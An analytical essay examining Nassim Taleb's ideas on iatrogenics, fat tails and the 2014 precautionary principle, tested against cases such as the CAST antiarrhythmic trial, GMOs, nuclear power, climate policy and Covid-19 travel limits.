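# Taleb's precautionary principle and iatrogenics: when is intervention warranted?

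## Iatrogenics: Taleb's warning about harmful intervention

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is an essayist and former options trader who writes about risk and rare events. In *Antifragile* (2012) he argues that people who step in to improve a complex system, such as a body, an economy or a country, often do more harm than good. He calls that harm iatrogenics, from *iatros*, the Greek word for healer. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) called for "severe limits" on genetically modified organisms because they saw a risk of ruin, a loss from which the world could not recover.

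The two positions seem hard to reconcile. A government that restricts a genetically modified crop is intervening in a complex system, and Taleb and his co-authors want it to do so before anyone has evidence of harm. A defender could reply that the crop is the intervention and the restriction merely stops it. Judging that reply requires some ideas that both arguments share about rare events, how things break and how far damage spreads.

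### Fat tails, fragility and systemic risk

Some quantities have no single case large enough to matter to the total. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so the heaviest person in a crowd barely shifts its combined weight. Wealth is different: one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Wealth has fat tails, which means that rare, very large cases dominate the total. Taleb and colleagues also give a formal definition. Take two independent draws, X₁ and X₂, from the same distribution of positive numbers. The distribution has fat tails if, as the threshold x rises,

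P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2.

An enormous sum almost always comes from one enormous draw rather than two fairly large ones. Experience is a poor guide to such a risk, because the event that will dominate the total may not have happened yet. Financial data from the 1980s onward looked stable, and risk managers who relied on them were unprepared for the 2008 crisis.

Something is fragile when the harm it suffers grows faster than the size of the shock. For example, a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. Suppose harm is the square of the dose. A steady dose of 2 then does harm of 4 each time. Doses that alternate between 0 and 4 have the same average, but their harm alternates between 0 and 16 and averages 8. If harm equalled the dose, the two schedules would do equal damage.

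By Jensen's inequality, when the harm curve bends upward, variation around an average dose raises the average harm. When harm is the square of the dose, the increase equals the variance of the dose, here 4. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, apply the same idea to cancer treatment, with the curve flipped so that a fragile response is concave. An upward-bending harm curve also explains why cautious testing at low doses can mislead. A tester who finds harm of 1 at a dose of 1 and extrapolates in a straight line will predict harm of 4 at a dose of 4, when the true harm is 16.

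In *Opacity*, an online notebook, Taleb argues from survival that large shocks must do disproportionately more harm than small ones. Close to eight thousand tiny earthquakes happen every day. If a coffee cup took damage from each in proportion to its force, it would have broken long ago, so a cup that is still whole must be nearly immune to small shocks and vulnerable to large ones. In *Antifragile*, a summary of Taleb's book, the blogger jacktlab objects that some fragile things do wear down in proportion, like a snowman in rising heat. That is a fair correction to the definition of fragility. Taleb's argument applies to things that have already survived many small shocks, including most bodies and ecosystems, and even for these it does not show where the breaking point lies.

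Taleb and colleagues distinguish local harm from systemic harm, which spreads. A pedestrian who crosses at the wrong moment does not cause other pedestrians to die, but the bank failures of 2008 spread from firm to firm. Connections can make harm systemic because linked losses can reinforce each other and produce fat tails, while independent losses tend to average out. Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for harm that is both systemic and fat-tailed, and they write that their concern "isn't mild iatrogenics, but the systemic case". Most of the medical evidence for iatrogenics concerns local harm, since a bad drug injures the people who take it and doctors can then stop prescribing it.

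### How treatment comes to do net harm

*Antifragile* defines iatrogenics as "damage from treatment in excess of the benefits", in a passage quoted in *Iatrogenics*, an article on the decision-making website Farnam Street. Taleb's example there is the removal of tonsils from children who did not need the operation. His 2014 co-authors use the word more loosely, for any harm that a healer does despite good intentions. An antibiotic that cures a patient and also breeds resistant bacteria is iatrogenic in the loose sense, but it is iatrogenic in the strict sense only if the resistance does more harm than the cure does good. Only the strict sense is a reason to leave the patient alone. Taleb calls intervention naive when the people intervening have not counted the harm they may do.

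Competent people keep doing net harm partly because the benefits of an intervention often appear before the harms. Patients who took rofecoxib, the painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, could feel their joint pain ease. The heart attacks came later and were hard to trace to the drug, since heart attacks have many possible causes. According to jacktlab, the drug led to at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease before its withdrawal. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage, and a generation passed before cancers appeared in the daughters of the women who had taken it.

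People who intervene also tend not to suffer for their mistakes. In *Skin in the Game* (Penguin, 2019), Taleb contrasts reckless pilots, who die in their own crashes, with the commentators who urged the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the removal of Libya's leader in 2011 but stayed safe at home. Doctors fall in between, since Taleb accepts that they bear some of the consequences of their work. But in a passage from the same book, quoted by Nat Eliason, he observes that a doctor's legal risk is immediate while the patient's long-term risk stays hidden. This encourages the doctor to do something now.

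This separation also slows learning. Taleb argues that flying became safer partly because crashes removed bad pilots, while nothing similar removes bad advisers. Medical history has a milder example of this. Taleb cites David Wootton's book *Bad Medicine*, which reports that a physician named Dietl showed in 1851 that bloodletting tripled the death rate in pneumonia. Doctors in France were still bleeding patients at the end of the century.

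Finally, many illnesses pass without treatment, so a doctor may credit a treatment for a recovery that would have happened anyway. A doctor who treats every comparable patient has no way to notice this error.

Taleb's usual remedy is *via negativa*, which means improving a system by removing a source of harm instead of adding a remedy. He borrows the term from theologians who described God by what God is not. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile*, explains that whoever adds something needs a theory on which the benefits exceed the side effects, and such theories are usually wrong. Few medicines will help a smoker as much as giving up smoking. But removal can also do hidden harm. jacktlab notes that a part which seems useless may be a backup, so that the system fails without it. The best reply jacktlab can find for Taleb is to remove recent additions first,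 since old features have had time to prove themselves. The rule then depends as much on how long a feature has been there as on whether the change adds or removes something.

### The encainide and flecainide trial

Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed these extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they did so without verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later tested whether they did.

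The investigators enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, which ought to have favoured the treatment. They randomly assigned 755 people to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had which. They stopped this part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

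| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rates were 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A cardiologist with twenty such patients on the drugs would have expected one or two deaths in ten months, and without the drugs probably one or none. Nobody could have seen the difference in a single practice, because some of these patients died in any case. Meanwhile, the heart monitor showed fewer extra beats, so the treatment appeared to be working. Taleb complains in *Skin in the Game* about people who mistake a single measurement, such as cholesterol, for health, and the count of extra beats was another such measurement.

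The case supports Taleb's account of hidden harm about as well as one case can, but it fits less well with what he and his colleagues conclude from such cases. They include the two drugs in an appendix of 18 medical interventions with bad side effects, and write that each had passed "best practices testing" that failed to reveal the harm. Here, though, a controlled trial exposed the harm that practice had hidden. The list also includes lobotomy and obsessive hygiene, which are poor examples of well-tested treatments.

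A list of failures also cannot show what share of treatments turn out badly, because it leaves out the treatments that worked. It does prove that serious harm can go unnoticed for years, and the variety of the entries suggests that this is not a fluke. Some of the entries are not strictly failures. The co-authors say that doctors still use the treatments in the lower part of the table, including antibiotics and hospital care, for their expected benefits.

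People can also draw too broad a lesson from a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, judges that regulators were right to warn against flecainide for patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart, but doctors then extended the warning to patients with other heart conditions whom the trial had never studied. If some of those patients would have done better on the drug, the fear of iatrogenics harmed them.

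### The severity rule

Taleb argues that the sicker a patient is, the more risk a treatment is worth. He illustrates this in *Opacity* with drugs for high blood pressure. The drug benefits 5.6% of patients whose blood pressure is only slightly above normal, 26% of those whose blood pressure is high, and 72% of those whose blood pressure is severe. Taleb assumes that the drug does the same harm in all three groups, so the benefit far exceeds the harm in the sickest patients but may not outweigh it in the mildest cases. He concludes that doctors should treat the severe cases and "really ignore" the patients who are not very ill.

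Taleb also argues that if a pill could make healthy people better with no downside, natural selection would probably have produced its effect already. Severe illness is rare, he reasons, so selection has had few chances to produce a cure, and human inventors have more room to improve on nature.

The figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Taleb draws. If a successful treatment is worth B to the patient and the drug does expected harm h to everyone who takes it, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of benefit exceeds h/B. The chance of benefit rises from 5.6% in the mild case to 72% in the severe one, so a severely ill patient should accept about thirteen times as much expected harm for the same benefit. This does not show that the mild case should go untreated. A one-in-eighteen chance of avoiding a stroke may justify a week of dizziness. Vaccination is the clearest counterexample,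 since doctors give vaccines to healthy people.

The assumption of constant harm is also doubtful, because a very sick body may tolerate a drug less well. Nor is it always clear how sick the rule should count a patient as being. Patients in the heart trial had a mild complaint, extra beats that most of them did not feel, and a grave underlying condition. A doctor who applied the rule to the extra beats would leave them untreated, but one who applied it to the underlying condition would treat them boldly, which would have killed some of them.

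A contributor to The Health Care Blog raised a different objection soon after *Antifragile* came out. The contributor agreed that doctors underestimate iatrogenics but worried about outside experts deciding for patients which benefits are trivial. Relief from haemorrhoids may look minor to Taleb but be worth a real risk to someone who has them. The objection seems right when the harm is local and falls on the person who takes the risk, but it is much weaker when the harm would fall on other people.

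### When *Antifragile* favours intervention

Taleb expected readers to think he opposed all intervention, and he tries to prevent this in a long passage of *Antifragile* that the law professor Josh Blackman reproduces. Taleb writes that he is arguing only against naive intervention and is "equally worried about underintervention when it is truly necessary". He thinks people do too much where the gain is small and too little in emergencies. He wants "staunch intervention" to protect the environment and to limit the distortions that large corporations cause.

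Taleb generally favours limits on size, concentration and speed. He says such limits may be free of iatrogenics, but offers no evidence for such a strong claim. For example, he supports speed limits on roads because the danger of an accident rises disproportionately with speed. Yet he also approves of the Dutch town of Drachten's decision to remove its street signs, which he says made the town safer because drivers paid attention again. He warns against using Drachten to argue for abolishing rules in general.

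Taleb says he wants "a systematic protocol" for deciding when to act, but the passage does not contain one. The two road examples come closest. An outside limit makes sense where harm accelerates with exposure, while people do better without one where small dangers keep them alert. Someone still has to determine which situation applies, and in the cases that worry Taleb most, they would have to do so before any damage is visible. These cases are large-scale environmental harm and the build-up of hidden potential damage, "the kind of thing we only notice when it is too late".

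## The 2014 precautionary principle and the argument from ruin

*Antifragile* did not settle who bears the burden of proof when damage would become visible only after it was too late to repair. In 2014, Taleb and colleagues proposed that nobody should take an action or adopt a policy with a suspected risk of severe worldwide harm to health or the environment unless there is "scientific near-certainty about its safety". This puts the burden of proof on those who propose the action, not on those who oppose it.

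Because the precautionary principle (PP) is so strict, Taleb and his co-authors invoke it only where harm could spread through the whole system and end in irreversible ruin, "such as the extinction of human beings". Everywhere else they accept ordinary risk management, which weighs harms against benefits. They write that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but that people could reasonably balance that case against other considerations.

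Older versions of the principle are looser, including the two reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. At Rio in 1992, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on anyone whose activity threatens health or the environment. Taleb and colleagues keep the Wingspread burden of proof, drop the Rio concern with cost, and apply their version to far fewer cases.

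Taleb and colleagues do not say how well founded a suspicion must be. The statistician Andrew Gelman sympathises with their concern about risks that strike everyone at once, but distrusts appeals to "the burden of proof" because they resemble a bet with only one side. A reader of his blog pointed out that almost anything is suspected by some crank. Taleb and colleagues consider a similar complaint, that their reasoning would oblige people to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, and answer that the monster could harm people only at Loch Ness. This answer rules out silly suspicions of local harm, but not of global harm.

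"The Precautionary Principle" includes a table showing where Taleb and his co-authors think the principle should apply. Thin-tailed quantities, such as body weight, produce extreme values far less often than fat-tailed ones.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle |

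Road deaths belong in the top left, since they do not spread and no single day accounts for most of a year's total. Pandemics belong in the bottom right, but so does the 2008 financial crisis, from which the world recovered. The table leaves out irreversibility, so anyone who used it without the definition would forbid too much. Taleb and colleagues place vaccination outside the PP because they see no systemic risk in it. They also exempt antibiotics, provided the scale of use stays local, which is hard to ensure when resistant bacteria travel.

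### Repeated exposure

A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing to win it back. Mathematicians call this state an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process that reaches it can never leave.

If each exposure to a danger carries the same independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. However small p is, the chance of survival approaches zero as the exposures continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

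That conclusion depends on p staying above some fixed level. If the risk instead halves each time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the risks add up to only 2%, and the chance of surviving every exposure is about 98%. If the risk declines more slowly, from 1% to a half of 1% to a third of 1% and so on, the total grows without limit and ruin is certain in the end, although survival is still about 87% likely after a million exposures. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give a general formula. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−Θt), where Θ is the average extinction rate up to that time. Long-run survival is possible only if the accumulated risk, Θt, never passes some ceiling.

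Some dangers may well decline this fast, because operators learn from small accidents. Taleb and colleagues agree that people learn to improve from local failures, but point out that a global failure leaves nobody to learn from it. A danger that gives no warning before it destroys everything is therefore unlikely to halve at that rate.

The formula also has little bearing on a single decision. Someone who takes one gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin and then stops will almost certainly survive. Taleb and colleagues reply that if one such gamble is reasonable, so is the next. This is a good argument against judging each proposal separately, as governments usually do, because nobody then adds up the total risk. The argument wouldn't apply to a government that set a lifetime limit on the risk of ruin, but that government would have to estimate risks that Taleb and colleagues think nobody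 can estimate.

### Infinite harm

Taleb and colleagues also argue that no benefit can justify even a single exposure to a risk of ruin, however small the risk. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Gains, they write, are "necessarily finite", so they cannot outweigh this expected harm.

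The NESS's 2014 blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* offers a counterexample in which physicists plan an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. The blogger would accept the gamble, and many people would agree.

Summing over all future time also produces unwanted infinities. If one beetle species dies out, the world is slightly worse off every year afterwards, and that loss also adds up to infinity. Taleb and colleagues limit the argument to complete destruction of "a system or an irreplaceable aspect of a system", but a beetle species could qualify as an irreplaceable aspect. A small permanent benefit would be infinite by the same arithmetic. If humanity's future is very long but finite, the harm from ruin is vast but finite, and its probability matters again.

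An older objection concerns choices between two dangerous options. In *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) raised it against people who assign infinite value to nature. They observed that an action with a high chance of saving a species then has the same expected value as one with a tiny chance. The same problem arises with infinite harm. If one policy carries a 1% chance of ruin and another a 50% chance, both have infinite expected harm, so comparing expected harms gives no reason to prefer the safer policy.

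One repair is to rank policies by their chance of ruin and consider everything else only to break ties. The policy with a 1% chance of ruin then beats the one with a 50% chance. But Colyvan and colleagues show that under such rankings, even a tiny chance of a higher-ranked good outweighs any certain gain in a lower-ranked one. Applied to ruin, this means people would have to accept any finite sacrifice, including mass poverty, to lower the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Bartha and DesRoches (2017), in *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment*, propose a relative kind of infinity that distinguishes large chances from small ones and still gives nature priority. This solves the ranking problem, but it does not help with the fusion experiment as long as avoiding ruin keeps absolute priority over finite benefits.

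### Nature's safety record

Taleb and colleagues say that ordinary risks are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of small variations a day for three billion years, which it could not have done if such variations were dangerous. They are answering the objection that if every chance of ruin above zero is unacceptable, people should not scratch their noses, since nobody can prove that the movement will not start a fatal chain of events.

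Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quantify a similar argument. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be only about one in a million. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly lower than one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests it is below one in 870,000.

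Survivorship bias could undermine this reasoning, since people who study their own past will always find that their ancestors survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it changes the upper limits by less than a factor of two if intelligent observers emerge through a single chance event. The bias makes the evidence uninformative only if observers need a very long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the researchers consider implausible.

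So the record shows only that natural risks are low, not that they are zero, and the infinite-harm argument works only if they are zero, because infinity multiplied by one in 870,000 is still infinity. If Taleb and colleagues may treat a small enough risk as zero, so may the people who propose a new technology, and the argument then depends on where the threshold lies and how good the evidence is.

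The three-billion-year record is also a record of life in general, which is more resilient than any one species. More than 99% of all species that ever existed are extinct. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge mass extinctions and describe nature as thin-tailed only at the scale of the planet and over shorter periods. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, on Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester adds that evolution puts no limit on how harmful a species can be, and cites the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. Europe recovered, so this was not ruin, but it is a reason to doubt that nature keeps risks small.

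These objections do not undermine the comparison between old and new risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits offer no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. A new technology lacks the long record that would be evidence of its safety.

### Why doubt calls for caution

Taleb and colleagues argue that shaky models are a reason for more caution, not a reason to ignore predictions of disaster. Suppose that engineers expect a project to bring a benefit of 5 units, and that a loss of 5 units would mean ruin. If the outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the chance of ruin is about one in 3.5 million. If the engineers are less sure and the standard deviation is 4, the expected benefit is still 5, but the chance of ruin is about one in 160. Very good outcomes also become more likely, but this doesn't reduce the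 chance of ruin.

In fat-tailed domains, the chance of ruin is already much higher, so added uncertainty is more dangerous. Taleb and colleagues argue that people who distrust climate models should therefore want more precaution, because the truth could be worse than the models predict.

The argument assumes that ruin is among the possible outcomes. Uncertainty about a bridge's safety raises the probability we should assign to a collapse, but not to human extinction, because no bridge can cause it. Anyone who cites uncertainty as a reason to invoke the precautionary principle therefore has to show first that the danger could lead to ruin.

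### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to two technologies that many people fear and reach opposite verdicts. A nuclear accident can do great harm, but scientists have studied the risks extensively, and the damage from a local plant would be far short of global. They therefore consider cost-benefit analysis good enough for small amounts of nuclear power. They would invoke the principle for large amounts, and they leave the threshold to "direct analysis". They also worry about nuclear waste, some of which stays toxic for hundreds of thousands of years, but treat it as another reason to limit the amount of nuclear power.

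Taleb and his co-authors argue that the precautionary principle applies to genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in any quantity, because living things multiply. When a modified crop breeds with wild plants, nobody can separate the two populations again. Small doses usually protect against fragility, but a small release of something that reproduces may not stay small. Human exposure is also wide. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, and corn is an ingredient in many processed foods.

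Farmers have altered crops for thousands of years, so Taleb and colleagues need to explain why genetic engineering is different. They say that traditional breeders make gradual changes in one place, where a harmful variety dies out before it can spread. Engineers can put a fish gene into a tomato, and farmers may then plant the result over huge areas before anyone has long experience of it. Planting a single crop on this scale, known as monoculture, increases the harm a mistake can do. Taleb and colleagues also cite a project to modernise an air traffic control system, which cost between $3 billion and $6 billion before its managers abandoned it because they could not evaluate the risks. They argue that if engineers cannot predict how a change will affect air traffic, they should not expect to predict how one will affect an ecosystem.

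The contrast with nuclear power is sound in that reactors do not reproduce. But a gene can spread widely without doing much harm, and Taleb and colleagues describe the harm only as "unknown downsides". Much of their specific evidence concerns pesticides in food and possible effects on health. One commenter on Gelman's blog asked what pesticide residues have to do with ruin, and it is hard to find an answer in the paper.

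### The dispute with biologists

In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues answered eleven criticisms from the biologist Trevor Charles. He asked how scientists could tell a global risk from a local one, and what source supported the claim that GMOs tend to "spread uncontrollably". He also objected that farmers grow ordinary crops in monoculture too, so the dangers of monoculture are not dangers of genetic modification.

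Parrott Lab, a crop genetics laboratory at the University of Georgia, disputes the catastrophe scenario. It reads Taleb and colleagues as fearing that modified genes will create a crop so attractive that the whole world plants it, and that a disease will then destroy the global food supply. The laboratory replies that biologists know of no way for genes to move on the necessary scale. No plant species grows everywhere, because different temperatures, soils and day lengths require different traits, and adapting a crop to one region takes many genes. Few plant diseases, if any, occur everywhere. And if such a crop were possible, conventional breeders could produce it too. These are strong objections to that scenario, but they do not rule out all others.

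The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue doubts that GMOs form a single class of risk. In *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), he compares two potatoes that lack the same type of starch. Scientists made one by genetic engineering and the other by mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause thousands of random mutations. As Taleb and colleagues apply the PP, only the engineered potato counts as a threat to the planet.

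Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues have also shifted their definition of a GMO. In the reply to Charles, it is any organism whose genes someone has modified in a targeted way, which would include a peanut with its allergy gene switched off. On their project page for *The Precautionary Principle*, they say they mean only transgenics, organisms that have received transferred genes. The reply cites a 2004 National Academy of Sciences ranking of breeding methods by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering, but the riskiest of all is mutagenesis, and one form of gene transfer between closely related species ranks as safer than conventionally crossing them. Taleb and colleagues respond that the ranking concerns genetic effects and that ecological effects might rank differently. That is possible, but it is a biological claim and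 they give little evidence for it.

Their main reply is that they are analysing risk, and that arguments from probability "do not require biological citations". They accuse their critics of the "carpenter fallacy", which is asking the carpenter who built a roulette wheel, rather than a probabilist, to explain roulette. Gelman liked the comparison. But a probabilist can calculate the odds only if someone has established how many pockets the wheel has and that it is fair. Similarly, although the formula (1 − p)ⁿ does not depend on biology, we need biological evidence to judge whether p is above zero for a modified potato, how far its genes travel and whether the damage would be permanent.

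Taleb and colleagues think they can avoid such questions by studying how the parts of a system connect, as researchers do with banks, power grids and epidemics. But those researchers also need to know what passes along the connections. An epidemiologist who knew every human contact but nothing about the disease could not tell whether an outbreak would become global. In practice, Taleb and colleagues do turn to biology. When Charles asks for a source, they cite a 2013 atlas of places where engineered plants have escaped. They also argue that a GMO is foreign to every ecosystem because none evolved alongside it. The NESS blogger replies that even invasive species damage ecosystems without causing total ruin, and considers them far riskier than GMOs.

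According to Taleb's *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, a valid rebuttal must show thin tails or the absence of systemic effects. Parrott Lab attempts this with its argument about gene movement, so by Taleb's own standard the biologists can answer with biology. But Taleb and colleagues are right that the biologists cannot assume their knowledge of genes covers everything that could go wrong.

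The evidence on the crops' performance is favourable. Klümper and Qaim's *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), which a commenter on Gelman's blog quotes, found that on average the technology had reduced chemical pesticide use by 37%, raised yields by 22% and increased farmers' profits by 68%. Taleb and colleagues object that crops which make their own insecticide may still leave more of it in food, and that weeds have evolved resistance to the herbicide glyphosate. Resistant weeds are a harmful side effect and expensive for farmers, but they are far from ruin.

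Farmers have grown these crops commercially for about thirty years without a global catastrophe, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if the crops carried a 7% risk of ruin every year, the chance of getting through thirty years unharmed would be about one in nine. A better reason to think the risk is far below 7% is that nobody has described a plausible way for a modified crop to cause ruin.

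## Which rule applies when acting and not acting are both dangerous

Taleb and his co-authors regard a genetically modified crop, not a limit on it, as the intervention, so they can call for severe limits on such crops and still warn against intervention. Both the precautionary principle and the argument about iatrogenics put the burden of proof on whoever disturbs a system that has long survived. A doctor who wants to medicate a mildly ill patient must show that the drug will do more good than harm, and a company that wants to release a new organism must show that it will not cause ruin. Stopping the company counts as *via negativa*. Taleb and his co-authors link the two ideas when they call the possible errors of a new technology "its iatrogenics".

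A technology becomes an intervention in this sense when people use it. Taleb told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, that he opposes releasing modified organisms into nature but not research on modifying them. That line is harder to draw when the research itself could cause a release, as with experiments on dangerous viruses.

### What Section XI allows

In Section XI of the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues explain what governments should do about a threat of ruin. They approve of obstruction and inaction, which slow down people who are risking everyone's survival. They also approve of barriers that keep a shock from spreading, so that people can keep experimenting where a mistake would do only local harm. Where nobody can build such a barrier, they accept other actions if scientists have rigorously checked the global effects.

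Taleb and colleagues reject "actions that are intended to prevent harm by additional intervention". One reason is that people mistake local harm for ruin and overreact, like a patient who undergoes dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. But they think added remedies are dangerous even when the threat of ruin is real, because a remedy can create a new systemic risk. They would rather reduce the activity behind the threat and rely on natural variation for the rest.

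Preferring removal to addition doesn't settle every case, because a barrier such as a quarantine station is itself an addition. The permission for well-checked actions may also never apply, since Taleb and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that controlled experiments cannot reveal every systemic effect in some complex systems. If nobody can complete the check, their rule forbids new remedies as firmly as new technologies. But they write that removal is "often" better and that people should prefer it "when possible", so the fairest reading is a strong presumption against added remedies, not a ban.

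Taleb and colleagues do not set out a procedure, but their advice amounts to four questions that a government could ask in order:

1. Could the harm spread through the whole system? If not, the government should weigh costs and benefits as usual.
2. Would the damage be irreversible? If not, it should again weigh costs and benefits.
3. Can people remove the source of the harm or put a barrier around it? If so, they should do that first.
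4. If they cannot, would the proposed remedy add a systemic risk of its own? If it would, the government should reject the remedy unless scientists can show that it is safe.

### Sparrows, golden rice and the climate

In the late 1950s, Mao Zedong's government set out to exterminate China's sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also eat insects, and the insects multiplied. Taleb told Walker that the campaign was a clear case of people disrupting nature on a large scale without understanding it. He also said it caused the Great Famine, but that overstates its role, since historians put much of the blame on forced collectivisation and the state's seizure of grain.

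The sparrows ate grain but threatened nobody with ruin, so under the four questions Mao's planners would have weighed ordinary harms and benefits. They could still have approved the campaign if they had forgotten that sparrows eat insects, which is the mistake Taleb calls naive intervention. A preference for removal would not have stopped the campaign either, because killing sparrows is a removal. Banning a new crop is also a removal, but sparrows had been part of the system for a very long time.

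Scientists engineered golden rice to contain a precursor of vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin can blind and kill children. Taleb and colleagues compare using genetically modified crops to fight hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They would rather add vitamins to ordinary food and change bad economic and agricultural policies. By their figures, the United States was turning more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, and that corn could have fed two-thirds of a billion people.

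Vitamin deficiency is a local harm because it does not spread from child to child. If modified crops carry a systemic risk, using golden rice to cure that deficiency would expose the whole world to ruin, which is a terrible trade. This conclusion depends entirely on whether the risk is systemic. Taleb and colleagues write that an error could turn the benefit into "a highly likely catastrophe", but they do not describe the catastrophe or explain why it is likely. Their alternatives, such as vitamin programmes, also need funding and help only the children they reach.

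The preference for removing the source works better for climate policy. In *Climate models and precautionary measures*, Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) ask what the right policy would be if nobody had a reliable climate model. They would still cut carbon dioxide emissions, because the harm from a pollutant grows faster than the dose and large emissions take the climate into conditions with no track record. Once scientists have shown that the human effect is large, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who deny the harm. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read objects to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming, as top-down tampering. It has the same aim as cutting emissions, but it adds a remedy with global effects instead of removing a source of harm.

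The climate scientist Judith Curry (2015) responded to the 2014 paper by asking whether climate change is a local or a global threat, and whether it risks ruin at all. Much of the expected damage, such as floods and failed harvests, is severe but not ruinous. Norman and colleagues rely on the claim that a complex system pushed too far "will not come back", and do not estimate the chance of ruin.

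A writer at The Stream complains that they also ignore the effects of heavy emissions cuts, and predicts mass poverty and starvation. That forecast is reasonable for sudden cuts, because billions of people depend on fossil fuels for food, heat and transport, but poor for gradual cuts made while other energy sources replace those fuels. By Taleb's own account of fragility, the speed of a change matters as much as its direction, but Section XI contains no advice about speed.

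### Vaccination and Covid-19

A vaccine is an added remedy, but it falls outside the precautionary principle because side effects usually affect only the person who received the dose. The oral polio vaccine is a partial exception because its weakened live virus occasionally spreads to other people and regains its strength, but even this is far from ruin. Governments can therefore compare the harm from a vaccine with the harm from the disease.

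Covid-19 is a harder case, because both the disease and the measures against it could do harm everywhere at once. On 26 January 2020, when China had already restricted the travel of tens of millions of people, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb urged governments to limit movement early in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (2020). They argued that contact tracing and isolating individual patients would not keep up with mass infection. Nobody yet knew how fast the virus spread or whether people without symptoms could pass it on. They thought temporarily reducing contact was the only approach that would work even if the estimates were wrong.

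They also argued that nearly all the uncertainty pointed towards a worse outcome. A few people infect very many others, so early averages tend to understate the rate of spread. Deaths lag behind diagnoses, so early death rates look too low. They were right on both points, but they did not mention that doctors miss many mild cases at the start of an outbreak, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is.

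In 2014, Taleb and colleagues wrote that someone who takes specific action against a threat is "almost guaranteed to induce unforeseen consequences". The 2020 note is much more hopeful: "the leverage of correctly selected extraordinary interventions can be very high". The two statements are consistent if travel limits count as barriers, as they can under Section XI. Taleb described travel limits this way to Walker, saying that the way to reduce a fat-tailed danger is to divide the system into parts. He wanted tests at the border, a modern version of the quarantine stations that ports once used.

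This defence works much better for a short, early closure than for a long lockdown. A border closure can keep a virus out only while the virus is still mostly elsewhere. Long restrictions also interrupt work, schooling and trade in many countries at once, and these losses can reinforce each other as bank failures do. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb admit that lower mobility "will cost something" but don't estimate how much or give a rule for when to stop. They say that failing to act would eventually "cost everything", if not in this pandemic then in a later one. This argument from repeated exposure supports a standing policy of early action against every dangerous outbreak. It does not show that Covid-19 itself threatened ruin, and the world survived it, though millions of people died.

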